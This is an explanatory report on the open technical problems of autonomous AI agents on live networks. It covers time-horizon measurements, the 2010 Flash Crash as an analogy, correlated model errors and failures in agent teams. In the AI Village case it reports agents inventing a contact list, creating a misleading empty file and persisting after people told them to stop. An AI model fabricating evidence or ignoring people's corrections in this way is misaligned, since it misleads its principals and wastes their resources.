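# Technical uncertainties about fully autonomous AI agents in live networks

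## Agents, autonomy and live networks

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal by choosing an action, observing the result and choosing again. Most agents that companies now deploy run on a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, which has learned from a great deal of text how to continue a piece of writing. Unlike a chatbot, which returns an answer for a person to act on, an agent can send emails, edit files or restart servers itself. Much of this happens on live networks, which connect real systems and users, so an agent's actions have effects outside its own computer. Engineers cannot yet say with much confidence how agents will affect one another on these networks, how far a mistake will spread, or how to establish afterwards what an agent did.

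### The agent loop

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study by Australia's Gradient Institute for the Australian government, describes the loop as three repeating steps: plan, act, observe. Suppose a company asks an agent to find out why its website is slow. The model receives the request as text, along with a list of the tools it may use, and writes a short plan and a first command, such as one that lists the busiest processes on the server. Ordinary software runs the command and adds the output to the model's input. The model then uses that output to write the next command, and the cycle repeats until the model writes that the job is finished or the run reaches a limit on time or money.

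In a fixed workflow, a programmer sets the order of the steps in advance. An agent can abandon an approach that fails and try another. This ability accounts for most of its usefulness, but it also means nobody can list the agent's actions beforehand. Chess engines and self-driving cars also run loops of this kind, each within one narrow domain.

The model is only one part of an agent. The software that runs the loop, called the harness, turns the model's text into actions and the outcomes back into text. Further software, the scaffold, supplies tools such as a web browser or a payment service, and usually some form of memory. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so an agent on a long job has to save notes and files and read them again later. *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) surveys newer agents that work in a lasting workspace, where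 files, browsers, logs and saved procedures remain from one task to the next. It lists the accumulation of errors over long runs among the main weaknesses of current systems. A lasting workspace adds to the problem because a wrong note saved during one task is part of the agent's input in later tasks.

### From approving every action to approving none

The harness also lets a person intervene. In the strictest setup, it pauses before each action and waits for approval. A looser setup sorts actions by risk, so that automatic rules approve small, reversible steps and a person reviews only those that are costly, irreversible or unusual. Under full autonomy, nobody approves individual actions before they take effect. Researchers dispute whether developers should allow this at all.

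A fully autonomous agent can have narrow permissions. Its principal, the person or organisation it acts for, still sets the goal. Someone may also watch the run and be able to stop it, but by the time that person reacts to an action, it has already happened.

A deployment's official place on the scale can also be misleading. Agents produce requests faster than people can study them, and Reid and colleagues describe how reviewers tend to over-trust the system, tire, and end up approving requests by reflex. A company that requires approval for everything may then be running its agents with close to full autonomy. Reid and colleagues suggest testing for this by slipping known-bad actions into the queue and counting how many the reviewers catch.

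### How long a task agents can complete

Longer tasks push deployments towards the autonomous end, because a person who has to approve every step of a day's work has saved little of the day. The usual measure of task length is the time horizon, which the nonprofit evaluator METR defines in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR gives an agent tasks with known human completion times, mostly in software, and fits a curve to the results. If *t* is the time a skilled person needs and *h* is the agent's 50% time horizon, the curve for the chance of success can be written as

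*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At *t* = *h* the chance is one half. Asking for 80% success shortens the horizon by a factor of 4^(1/*b*), so fourfold if *b* is 1.

METR estimated a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5, which it added to its chart in August 2025. By May 2026, it was warning that its tasks gave unreliable figures above 16 hours. Its update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), followed on 20 November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added tasks that would take people far longer, along with more open-ended ones, and found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially. On the original chart, horizons had doubled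 every four months.

A time horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person, not how long an agent runs unattended. METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a 16-hour task would take an agent a few hours. It does not publish exact running times because they vary with the provider and the set-up.

The growth rate of AI time horizons looks more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong, carried the uncertainty in human completion times through the whole calculation. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variant, but a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a reported horizon of 10 hours could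 be anything from about 4 to 23 hours. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for an AI barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. A tenfold increase from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

A harsher criticism concerns real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's trend with data that OpenAI and Google released on AI use inside the two companies. One extrapolation gives a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success for 1 September 2026. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). The larger numbers are reconstructed from a composite benchmark score, so the comparison counts against the extrapolations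 more than against METR's own measurements. Still, a gap that large is hard to explain by the choice of index alone. METR's new tasks also show that models are weak where judgment matters. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful.

Another limit of the measure matters more for live networks. METR's main tasks are self-contained and well specified, software can score them, and a failed attempt has no consequences for the tester. An agent fails about half of its attempts at tasks at its 50% horizon, and on a live network the effects of failed attempts remain, as do those of successful ones.

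### What a live network adds

Developers usually test an agent in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep the agent's actions from reaching outside systems. The tester knows everything in the sandbox and can reset it after each run.

On a live network, other people and programs respond to an agent's actions, and some change their behaviour as a result. Messages can arrive late or not at all. An agent that orders a payment and receives no confirmation cannot tell whether the order or the confirmation was lost, and if it tries again, it may pay twice. The agent also shares resources such as databases, stock and server capacity with other users, so a thousand agents each making a reasonable number of requests can together bring down a service. A company can restore a deleted file if it has a backup, but some effects are permanent, such as the disclosure of a customer's medical record.

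Agents in live networks also interact with one another, often without anyone having planned it. A multi-agent system is two or more agents whose actions affect one another, whether or not anyone designed them to interact. When Reid and colleagues consulted Australian and other industry representatives in 2026, they found that companies rarely connected agents on purpose, except in coding products that start several agents to work on parts of one job. But agents working for different employees could already interact through a shared document, calendar or codebase, and customers had begun sending their own agents to services built for people.

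### Interaction, error propagation and verification

These conditions leave three technical questions open.

- Interaction: what will agents do when they meet? If one shop's agent always prices a book 10% above a rival's, and the rival's agent always matches that price, the price climbs without limit although each agent follows its instructions.
- Error propagation: how far will a mistake travel? An agent that reads a sum in yen as dollars passes it to a second agent, which pays it.
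- Verification: how can anyone establish, from evidence other than the agent's own word, what it did or will do? An agent reports that it has backed up a database, and nobody has looked for the backup.

The climbing price is a feedback loop, in which an agent's output returns, through others, as its own input. Mistakes can travel the same way. Reid and colleagues describe a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies each have a computer, an email account and a memory, and share a chat and a file system. In mid-2025, four of these agents were organising an event when one of them, OpenAI's o3, invented a list of 93 contacts. It asked another agent, a version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, to look the list up. Sonnet created an empty file whose name suggested an exported mailing list, and every agent that later found the file treated it as proof that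 the list was real. The four searched for four days, although people repeatedly told them that there was nothing to find. Each agent lost more than eight hours before a person ended the search. The file alone carried the belief from one agent to the next, without any message. Mixing models from different companies is often recommended to guard against shared blind spots, but it did not prevent this mistake.

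Verification usually starts from the transcript, the stored record of an agent's inputs, written reasoning and actions. The written reasoning, known as the chain of thought, is useful evidence but may not reflect everything that determined the action. When several agents are involved, verification also requires attribution, which means establishing which agent caused an observed effect and who ran it. Reid and colleagues describe three ways attribution can fail. The records may be incomplete. They may be complete but not show which of several thousand steps was decisive. Or there may be no decisive step because the harm resulted from many actions that were each reasonable, in which case better logging will not identify a responsible agent.

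### What more testing can settle

Some of this uncertainty comes from not knowing the value of a fixed quantity. Suppose an agent misreads 2% of the invoices it handles. A test on 1,000 invoices estimates that rate with a standard error of about 0.44 percentage points, and a test on 100,000 reduces the standard error to about 0.04. More testing reduces the uncertainty as long as the agent keeps handling the same kind of invoices.

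Uncertainty also arises because the environment changes in response to the agents. For example, an agent might book hotel rooms late in the evening, when hotels cut the price of unsold rooms, and find a bargain nine times out of ten in trials. If thousands of people then started using it, hotels could notice and stop cutting prices, and the success rate would collapse. The trials would have measured the rate correctly, but the agents' success would have changed the market. A larger trial would only have measured the original rate more precisely.

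Testing whole systems helps with part of this. Agents that pass every test alone can still fail together, so Reid and colleagues recommend putting all of them in a controlled environment, letting them interact over many rounds, and adding delayed replies, corrupted messages and missing partners. These tests show how the agents react to one another, but not how parties outside the test would react, such as the hotels or a competitor who has yet to see the system at work.

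### Three settings and the means of checking

Who controls the other agents affects how complete a rehearsal can be and how much anyone can reconstruct after a failure, such as an order for 10,000 machine parts that nobody wanted. Reid and colleagues distinguish settings by the least governance that any two interacting agents share.

Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent. If its planning and purchasing agents together produced an order, an investigator can read both transcripts, check what each agent had permission to do, stop both agents, and run them again in a sandbox. The work may be slow because the relevant facts are scattered across several agents' records, but the organisation has the authority to collect them all.

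Under federated governance, several organisations deploy agents under agreed rules, as on a marketplace. The buyer still has its own transcripts. For records of the seller's side, it depends on what the rules require the seller or the marketplace to record and hand over, and the seller may have commercial reasons to hand over little. The buyer can stop only its own agent, and it can rehearse with the seller's agent only if the seller agrees.

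An open environment has no central authority, and common standards exist only where participants adopt them voluntarily. The buyer may have only the messages it received, an account name and the effects on its own systems. It may be unable to establish who ran the other agent, or whether there was one. For this setting, the paper recommends starting from distrust, and containing and verifying each interaction as it happens, because there may be nobody to ask later.

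According to the paper, an organisation enters a less governed setting by choosing to operate there. The paper's warning about customer service complicates this. A company may build a service agent for human customers and reasonably classify it as a system that the company alone governs. If a customer then uses an agent to talk to the service agent, the company is dealing with an agent it does not govern, and it may not know this.

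## Automated traders in the crash of 6 May 2010

Companies ran autonomous programs on live networks long before they had language models, and by 2010 such programs did a large part of the trading on US markets. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by about 5% in five minutes and then recovered, with no news to explain either movement. The Flash Crash temporarily wiped out nearly $1 trillion in market value, according to UC Santa Cruz (2016). It is the best-documented case of simple automated agents producing an outcome that nobody designed them to produce.

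These programs were agents in a minimal sense. The most discussed one repeatedly measured how much the market had traded in the past minute and sold a fixed proportion of that amount, without anyone approving its individual orders.

The official account of the crash is the *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets. CFTC staff wrote the final findings, released on 30 September 2010, with staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates share trading.

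### What people knew beforehand

Exchanges already knew that a fall in price could cause further falls. Many investors leave stop orders, which are standing instructions to sell if the price drops to a certain level, and each sale can push the price down to the level that triggers the next. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange had a safeguard against this, called Stop Logic.

Economists also had a theory of crashes without bad news. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues cite a 2008 model by Huang and Wang in *The Flash Crash*, a study whose first version fed into the official findings. In Huang and Wang's model, the professional traders who buy from sellers in a hurry find it costly to be always present, so they keep their capacity small. A sudden excess of sell orders can then overwhelm them.

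The official account centres on a large order that looked routine. It came from Waddell & Reed, a Kansas mutual fund company that had made similar trades for decades, according to Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters*.

### From 2:32 to 3:08 p.m.

The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. One contract was worth a little over $50,000. Bad financial and political news from Europe had unsettled traders all day. *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (Berman, 2010), a speech by an SEC official who worked on the inquiry, reports that standing offers to buy fell from about 100,000 contracts at the start of the day to fewer than 50,000 by mid-afternoon. Offers close to the current price, which traders could observe, had stayed stable, so the market looked healthier than it was.

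At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, Waddell & Reed started a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect against a fall in the shares it held. The program was set to sell 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute, regardless of the price or how quickly the sale was going.

At first, investors who wanted to hold the contracts helped absorb the selling. So did arbitrageurs, who bought the cheap futures and sold the corresponding shares, which spread the selling pressure to the stock market. High-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade many times a second and seldom hold much for long, also bought. The 16 accounts that Kirilenko and colleagues put in this class never held more than about 4,000 contracts between them, a small fraction of what Waddell & Reed wanted to sell.

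By 2:40, there were offers to buy only about 15,000 contracts. The steep fall began about a minute later. High-frequency traders sold about 2,000 contracts that they had bought shortly before, and with few other buyers, they sold largely to one another. The CFTC and SEC staff compared this to a game of hot potato. In 14 seconds just before the low point, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half the total volume, but bought only about 200 more than they sold.

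At 2:45:28, with offers to buy fewer than 1,050 contracts left, Stop Logic paused the E-mini for five seconds. Its price had fallen nearly 5% in three and a half minutes. The safeguard triggers when a chain of stop orders would move the price beyond a set range, which for the E-mini was 6 index points. During the pause, traders can enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades take place, and the market reopens with an auction. Trading resumed at 2:45:33, and the price began to rise almost at once. By then the sell program had sold about 35,000 contracts, and it sold the rest while the price was rising.

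Many individual shares were still falling. Accenture traded at $39.98 at 2:46, at one cent at 2:49, and at $39.51 by 2:50. Between 2:40 and 3:00, investors made over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities at least 60% above or below their 2:40 prices. Most prices were back to normal by 3:08.

SEC staff interviewed the firms that had stopped buying. The firms said their own safeguards had led them to stop, either because prices had moved so fast that they hit internal limits on risk or losses, or because they suspected that the data were wrong. The staff had expected to hear about disputes between exchanges and differences in trading rules. Each firm had good reason to stop, but so many stopped at once that hardly anyone was left to buy. Berman noted that when Procter & Gamble was down 23%, there was not $25 million in the whole market to buy its shares, and they were down 36% before they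 recovered.

### Volume as a sign of demand

The sell program used trading volume as a proxy for demand. On most days this is sensible, because heavy trading usually means that many people want to buy, so a large seller can sell more without moving the price. On 6 May, though, much of the volume came from intermediaries reselling contracts they had just bought, some of them from the program itself. The program's sales increased trading volume, which led it to sell more. Berman concluded that the program sold much faster than might have been anticipated and that investors who wanted to hold the contracts could not keep up.

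A much smaller loop shows when this kind of process runs away. In spring 2011, a researcher in Michael Eisen's biology laboratory looked on Amazon for *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book on genetics. Eisen reports in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* that used copies started at $35.54, while the cheaper of two new copies cost $1,730,045.91.

The two sellers of new copies, profnath and bordeebook, were setting their prices by program. As The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011) explains, profnath charged 0.9983 times bordeebook's price, just below its rival. Bordeebook in turn charged 1.270589 times profnath's price, a figure that Gizmodo's *How a Book Accidentally Gets Priced at $23 Million on Amazon* quotes from Eisen. If *p*ₙ is a seller's price after *n* rounds, then

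*p*ₙ₊₁ = 0.9983 × 1.270589 × *p*ₙ ≈ 1.268 × *p*ₙ

so the price rises by almost 27% each round. After ten rounds it has grown by a factor of 1.268¹⁰, or about 10.8. On the day of the discovery, bordeebook's price was about $2.2 million. Ten rounds from there give $23.7 million, which matches the peak of $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. Then profnath noticed, and the climb ended.

Neither rule is dangerous alone. Against a rival whose price a person sets, each program would choose one price and stay there. What matters is the product of the two multipliers. Above 1, any price grows without limit. At exactly 1, the price stays wherever it happens to be, so a typing error would persist indefinitely. The loop is stable only when the product is below 1, because disturbances then fade: with a product of 0.9, about 35% of an error remains after ten rounds. (A loop with nothing but multipliers would then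 drift towards a price of zero, so a seller would also need a minimum price.)

The sell program can be put in the same form with some simplification. Let *B* be the volume per minute that has nothing to do with the program, *s*ₜ the number of contracts it sells in minute *t*, and *k* the number of further trades that each of those contracts sets off among other traders within the minute. Then

*s*ₜ₊₁ = 0.09 × (*B* + (1 + *k*) × *s*ₜ)

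and the multiplier around the loop is 0.09 × (1 + *k*). If nobody resells, *k* is 0 and the program settles at sales of about 10% of *B*. If each contract sets off five more trades, the multiplier is 0.54 and sales settle at about 20% of *B*, twice as fast. Once *k* passes about 10, the multiplier exceeds 1 and sales grow every minute until the order is complete. These values of *k* are only illustrations, and the real loop also ran through falling prices. But *k* depends entirely on other traders, so Waddell & Reed could not have worked out from its own rule how fast the program would sell.

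### The dispute over the cause

CME Group, which owns the Chicago exchange, objected within a day of the official findings. It pointed out that the 75,000 contracts made up only 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume (CME Group, 2010). The seller accounted for less than 5% of sales during the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall, and it did more than half of its selling as prices rose.

SEC staff had known about the last point since May, and at first it had made them, too, reluctant to blame the order. The 5% figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because a program that sells 9% of the *previous* minute's volume will fall below 9% of current volume whenever trading accelerates. If volume doubles within a minute, its share is 4.5%. The official argument was also that the order changed how other traders behaved some minutes later, which a seller's share of the volume can neither prove nor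 disprove. CME Group also had an interest in the answer. CME Group (2015) later maintained that it and the regulators had concluded that the futures market did not cause the crash. This is hard to reconcile with the findings that the first collapse occurred in CME Group's own contract.

High-frequency traders were the other early suspects. Kirilenko and colleagues compared their trading during the crash with the three days before it, second by second, and found that the relationship between their holdings and price changes had not changed. Their share of E-mini volume fell from about 34% to 29%. These findings are evidence against the idea that their programs malfunctioned or that the traders set out to push the market down. They may still have made the fall worse, since a strategy that is harmless in a calm market can do damage in a thin one. Kirilenko and colleagues explicitly draw no causal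 conclusions from these comparisons.

In April 2015 the CFTC (2015) charged Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader in Britain, with manipulating the E-mini and contributing to the conditions that led to the crash. He had practised spoofing, placing orders he intended to cancel so that others would see supply or demand that did not exist. The CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016) describes how his program kept four to six very large sell orders a few price steps above the best offer and moved them whenever the market came close. On 6 May 2010 the program ran for more than four hours and changed its orders over 81,000 times. Those orders made up 20–29% of all offers to sell.

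Sarao admitted the allegations, pleaded guilty to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud, and accepted penalties of more than $38 million. A judge sentenced him to a year of home detention in January 2020, after prosecutors praised his cooperation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 'flash crash' gets no jail for spoofing* (2020).

All this establishes that Sarao broke the law, but it establishes much less about his role in the crash. According to the court order, his orders contributed to an imbalance, which contributed to a loss of liquidity (the ease of trading without moving the price), which in turn contributed to the crash. Because he settled, no trial tested these links. The timing also complicates this account, because his program cancelled its orders at 2:40, about a minute before the steep fall. The orders could have weakened the market beforehand,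 but they were no longer active during the worst minutes.

In *The Flash Crash*, Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) used every E-mini order message in the top ten price levels to test whether an excess of sell orders far from the current price, like Sarao's, predicts a later fall. They found almost no relationship and judged it highly unlikely that he had caused the crash. Waddell & Reed's order, in an already nervous market, was enough to explain the data. They could not rule Sarao out altogether, because some traders' programs might have been monitoring for such distant orders.

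Other studies emphasize that trading is spread over many venues. Menkveld (2017) argues that arbitrage between markets weakened. Arbitrageurs normally connect a large seller in one market to buyers in others, and without them the seller can reach only the buyers in its own market. This fits the official account and helps explain why one firm's sale had such an effect. *Exchange-Traded Funds, Market Structure, and the Flash Crash* reports that measures of fragmentation help explain the extreme price movements.

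The recovery has two possible explanations. Most accounts attribute it to the five-second pause. But Aldrich and colleagues found that public reports of trades in a large S&P 500 fund had been arriving later and later since the crash began. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the reports were marked as late, and prices recovered immediately afterwards. Perhaps traders returned because they could trust the data again. Aldrich and colleagues call this idea preliminary, and Berman's interviews are evidence against it, since most of the firms that had withdrawn used direct feeds from the exchanges and did not consider the public delays much of a problem.

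### Why the records did not settle it

Investigators had far more evidence than most accidents leave, but no single record covered everything. The CFTC assembled the futures data within weeks because the E-mini trades on one exchange. The SEC took until mid-August to combine the share data, which each exchange kept in its own format, and even then analysed them mostly minute by minute. People who supplied the data warned that nobody could reconstruct the day to the millisecond, although many of the programs had traded within milliseconds.

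The academic studies each lacked a different part of the data. Kirilenko and colleagues could see which of some 15,000 accounts had made each E-mini trade, but not the orders that never led to a trade, which included almost all of Sarao's. Aldrich and colleagues had data on the orders, but it did not identify the traders.

Better records would have fixed the sequence of events more precisely. The combined data showed that futures collapsed before shares, which ruled out the theory that the fall in shares set off the fall in futures. But a claim about cause also depends on what would have happened otherwise, for example if Waddell & Reed had spread its sales over five hours or if Sarao had not traded that day. To find out, an investigator would have to rerun the afternoon with one thing changed. Aldrich and colleagues note that this is impossible, because analysts do not have the trading programs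 and the human traders' decisions are not repeatable. They instead built a simulation in which a large sell order produces a crash under similar conditions. It shows that the mechanism in the official explanation could have caused the crash, but they acknowledge that other explanations are possible.

The crash may also have happened without any single decisive action, a possibility that Reid and colleagues raise for agents. Selling in proportion to volume and withdrawing from a market whose prices looked wrong were both reasonable rules.

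### Fixed rules and a central pause

The condition for a runaway loop also applies to language-model agents. It is hard to test for here too, because the multiplier depends on the whole system and a developer who tests one agent alone sees only part of it. Separate safeguards pose the same problem for these agents as for automated traders. If every company's agent stops when conditions look abnormal, each company protects itself, but together they may withdraw a service that everyone else relies on.

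The multiplier is much harder to calculate for language-model agents. The booksellers' programs followed such rigid rules that Eisen could work them out from the prices on a public web page. A language-model agent, even one that trades shares, has no fixed multiplier, because its response to the same price can change with the wording of its instructions or with a note it saved last week. This flexibility might help, since a model may well recognise that no book about flies is worth $23 million, but the agents in the AI Village had the same ability and still spent four days on an invented mailing list.

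The E-mini also had a central pause, because one exchange handled every order and could stop all participants at once. Shares, however, traded in many places. CME Group's timeline shows that the New York Stock Exchange put Procter & Gamble, 3M and Accenture into a slower trading mode that afternoon, but their prices kept falling as orders moved to other venues. The SEC then approved pauses that applied across exchanges whenever a share moved 10% within five minutes. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, the regulators' advisory committee thought the E-mini's five-second pause had worked well on 6 May but might be too short if major news broke.

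The E-mini market was a federated setting in which an operator could halt every participant and a regulator could demand their records. Agents that meet through email or public websites have no such operator. Exchanges could also cancel trades made at absurd prices, but nobody can undo a data leak this way.

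## How errors grow in teams of agents: controlled experiments

Researchers can give the same task to the same language models in a sandbox many times and change only how the agents work together. They can't make this kind of comparison for the flash crash of 6 May 2010, because nobody can rerun that afternoon with one trader missing. The results of the sandbox experiments are easiest to interpret using a simple model of how errors accumulate.

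### The arithmetic of long tasks

Suppose a task takes *n* steps, each step succeeds with probability *p*, and any failed step makes the task fail. The task then succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right completes 82% of 20-step tasks, but only 37% of 100-step tasks.

Adding a checker that examines every step, catches nine errors in ten and has them corrected would cut the error rate per step from 1% to 0.1%. A 100-step task would then succeed about 90% of the time, up from 37% without the checker. Success would fall to 37% only at 1,000 steps, so the checker allows tasks ten times as long at the same risk of failure. On these figures, having a second agent review the first one's work looks clearly worthwhile.

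The model assumes that steps fail independently, which they rarely do. Suppose an agent makes no errors in the half of its runs where it understands its instructions, but gets 2% of steps wrong in the half where it misreads them. Its average error rate is still 1% per step, yet it completes 57% of 100-step tasks instead of the 37% the model predicts, because its errors are concentrated in half of the runs. The average error rate per step is therefore not enough to predict how often long tasks succeed. Checking also becomes less effective when errors are linked, because a checker that misreads the instructions in the same way as the agent will approve every resulting mistake.

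The model also assumes that agents never repair their errors. An agent that runs a faulty program and sees an error message will often fix the fault. If it repairs half of its errors, it completes 61% of 100-step tasks. Repair is very common. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, examined 500 debates in which a team of agents had reached the correct answer, and found at least one error in 91.2% of them. That figure would be zero under the simple model, which treats any error as causing the whole task to fail.

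### Why a vote helps less than it should

A cheap way to check an agent is to run three and take the majority answer. If each is wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong with probability

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

or 2.8%. If the three always err together, it is wrong 10% of the time, and the extra agents have added only cost. Most real cases lie in between. Say that 5% of tasks mislead every agent, and that errors on the rest are independent. A vote of three is then wrong about 5.8% of the time, and no number of extra agents can bring that below 5%.

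Copies of one model tend to make the same errors because they share gaps in knowledge and habits in handling ambiguous instructions. Their answers differ only because the software picks each word partly at random, using probabilities that the model supplies. This randomness helps when two answers have similar probabilities, but when a wrong answer has a very high probability, nearly every copy will write it. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) separates the shared error from the random error on questions that call for a rough numerical estimate. Once the average error on each question is subtracted, the errors of two copies are almost uncorrelated, so averaging many copies removes the random error but leaves the average error on the question.

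Using different models helps less than expected because they often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with one third if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often. More accurate models did too, even when they came from different companies, which suggests that better models will not remove the problem.

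A standard formula from survey statistics turns such correlations into a number of independent votes. If *k* judges vote and the average correlation between the errors of two judges is *φ*, the panel is worth

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *φ*)

independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine were worth 2.18 judges, and even an endless supply of similar models would be worth only about 2.6. The panel scored 72.0% and its best member 71.8%. Where all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time.

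In Kohli's test, the correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen. People often disagreed, so some of these "errors" are defensible readings. But ambiguity would have affected the human annotators too, and they scored 5.8 on the same measure.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers, including newer systems such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Every model was wrong on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, while the correlations between pairs of models predicted about seven. A vote can only choose among the answers it receives, so no vote could have scored above 95% on this set. Seventeen is a small number, and an error in the answer key would look like a mistake shared by all the models. Still, Chen found a similar excess of shared failures on programming tasks, which were graded by running the code.

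Researchers disagree about whether to mix models at all. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* reports that none of several thousand mixed teams did significantly better than the best team made of copies of one model, while Chen found that a diverse team beats copies when its members are about equally good. These results are compatible, because mixing usually means adding weaker models to the best one. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3% and the best single model 90.5%, although for 98.4% of the questions at least one of the 15 had the right answer. It is probably better to use only the best model for a certain kind of question when it is already known, but it is hard to know in advance which model that is.

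### What goes wrong inside a team

A vote combines finished answers. Agents that work as a team also divide up the job and build on one another's partial results, which creates further ways to fail. The standard catalogue of these comes from Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* They collected transcripts from seven popular frameworks for building agent teams and sorted the failures into 14 types under three headings:

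- System design, about 44% of the failures. An agent ignores a requirement of the task, repeats a step it has already completed, or does not recognise that the job is finished.
- Misalignment between agents, about 32%. An agent guesses where it should have asked, disregards what a colleague reported, or acts against its own written reasoning.
- Verification, about 24%. The team stops too early, checks only superficially, or approves a wrong result.

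Six human experts developed the categories by reading transcripts and revising the definitions until they applied them consistently. Their agreement reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A language model then did the labelling, which made it possible to cover 1,642 transcripts. Its agreement with the experts had a kappa of 0.77.

The percentages are a poor guide to current systems because the teams ran on models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, which later models have far surpassed. They also don't measure how much damage each type of failure does. But later studies still use the categories. Cemri and colleagues also tried to repair one of the systems. Clearer role descriptions raised its success rate on a set of programming tasks by 9.4 percentage points, and a changed workflow with a check against the overall goal raised it by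 15.6. The system still failed more than half of the tasks, so poor organisation explained only part of the failures.

To study how such failures develop, Pitre and colleagues ran 7,300 debates on subjects from medicine to finance, using open-weight models (those whose developers publish the model itself). They examined the 3,211 debates that ended in a wrong answer after more than one round. Errors of reasoning were equally common in failed and successful debates, at 35% of each. But a wrong framing of the problem persisted in 60% of the failed debates and 8% of the successful ones, and agents agreed too early in 71% of the failed debates and 20% of the successful ones. Part of this contrast is true by definition, since a team that ends up wrong has failed to correct something. The equal rates of reasoning error are more informative, because they imply that making each agent somewhat more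 careful would not have separated the successful debates from the failed ones.

Many of the failures began in the second round, when the agents first read one another's answers and a correct minority often switched to the majority's answer. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same pattern in a forecasting experiment. It also describes a different failure in a team that worked in sequence, where the later agents turned what they received into a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. The empty mailing-list file in the AI Village had a similar effect.

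In Pitre and colleagues' experiments with debating agents, increasing the team from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce failures, nor did assigning roles or putting one agent in charge. Giving the agents access to documents cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of questions that required combining several facts. A document can contradict an answer that all the agents share, which another agent running on the same model is unlikely to do.

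### One agent against four kinds of team

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) ran the largest controlled comparison, reported in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They tested a single agent against four kinds of team on six benchmarks, with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, for a total of 260 combinations. Every combination had the same tools, instructions and overall computing budget. In an independent team, the agents work alone and a program joins their outputs without comparing them. A centralised team has an orchestrator, an agent that hands out the work and checks the results. In a decentralised team, the agents debate with one another. A hybrid team has both an orchestrator and direct contact between members.

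The effect of using a team depended heavily on the task. On financial analysis, centralised teams raised the average score from 34.9% to 63.1%, a relative gain of 80.8%. One agent could read the regulatory news while a second searched company filings and a third assessed the effect on operations. On a planning benchmark in Minecraft, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, and independent teams scored 17.0%, compared with 56.8% for a single agent. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see, and spent much of its budget on messages about it. Across all six benchmarks, using a team lowered scores by an average of 0.3%.

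The study reports that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures measure the extra computing work that coordination failures cause, which Kim, Gu and colleagues estimate from the text the agents produce. They do not mean that an independent team makes 17 times as many mistakes as one agent. To measure actual failure, the researchers divide the team's failure rate by the single agent's, and get a ratio of about 1.1 to 1.3. The last column below applies this second definition to the average success rates they report, and gives even smaller differences.

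| Structure | Average success | Amplification of work | Failure rate relative to one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 46.6% | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 17.2 | 1.18 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 7.8 | 0.98 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 5.1 | 1.03 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 4.4 | 1.01 |

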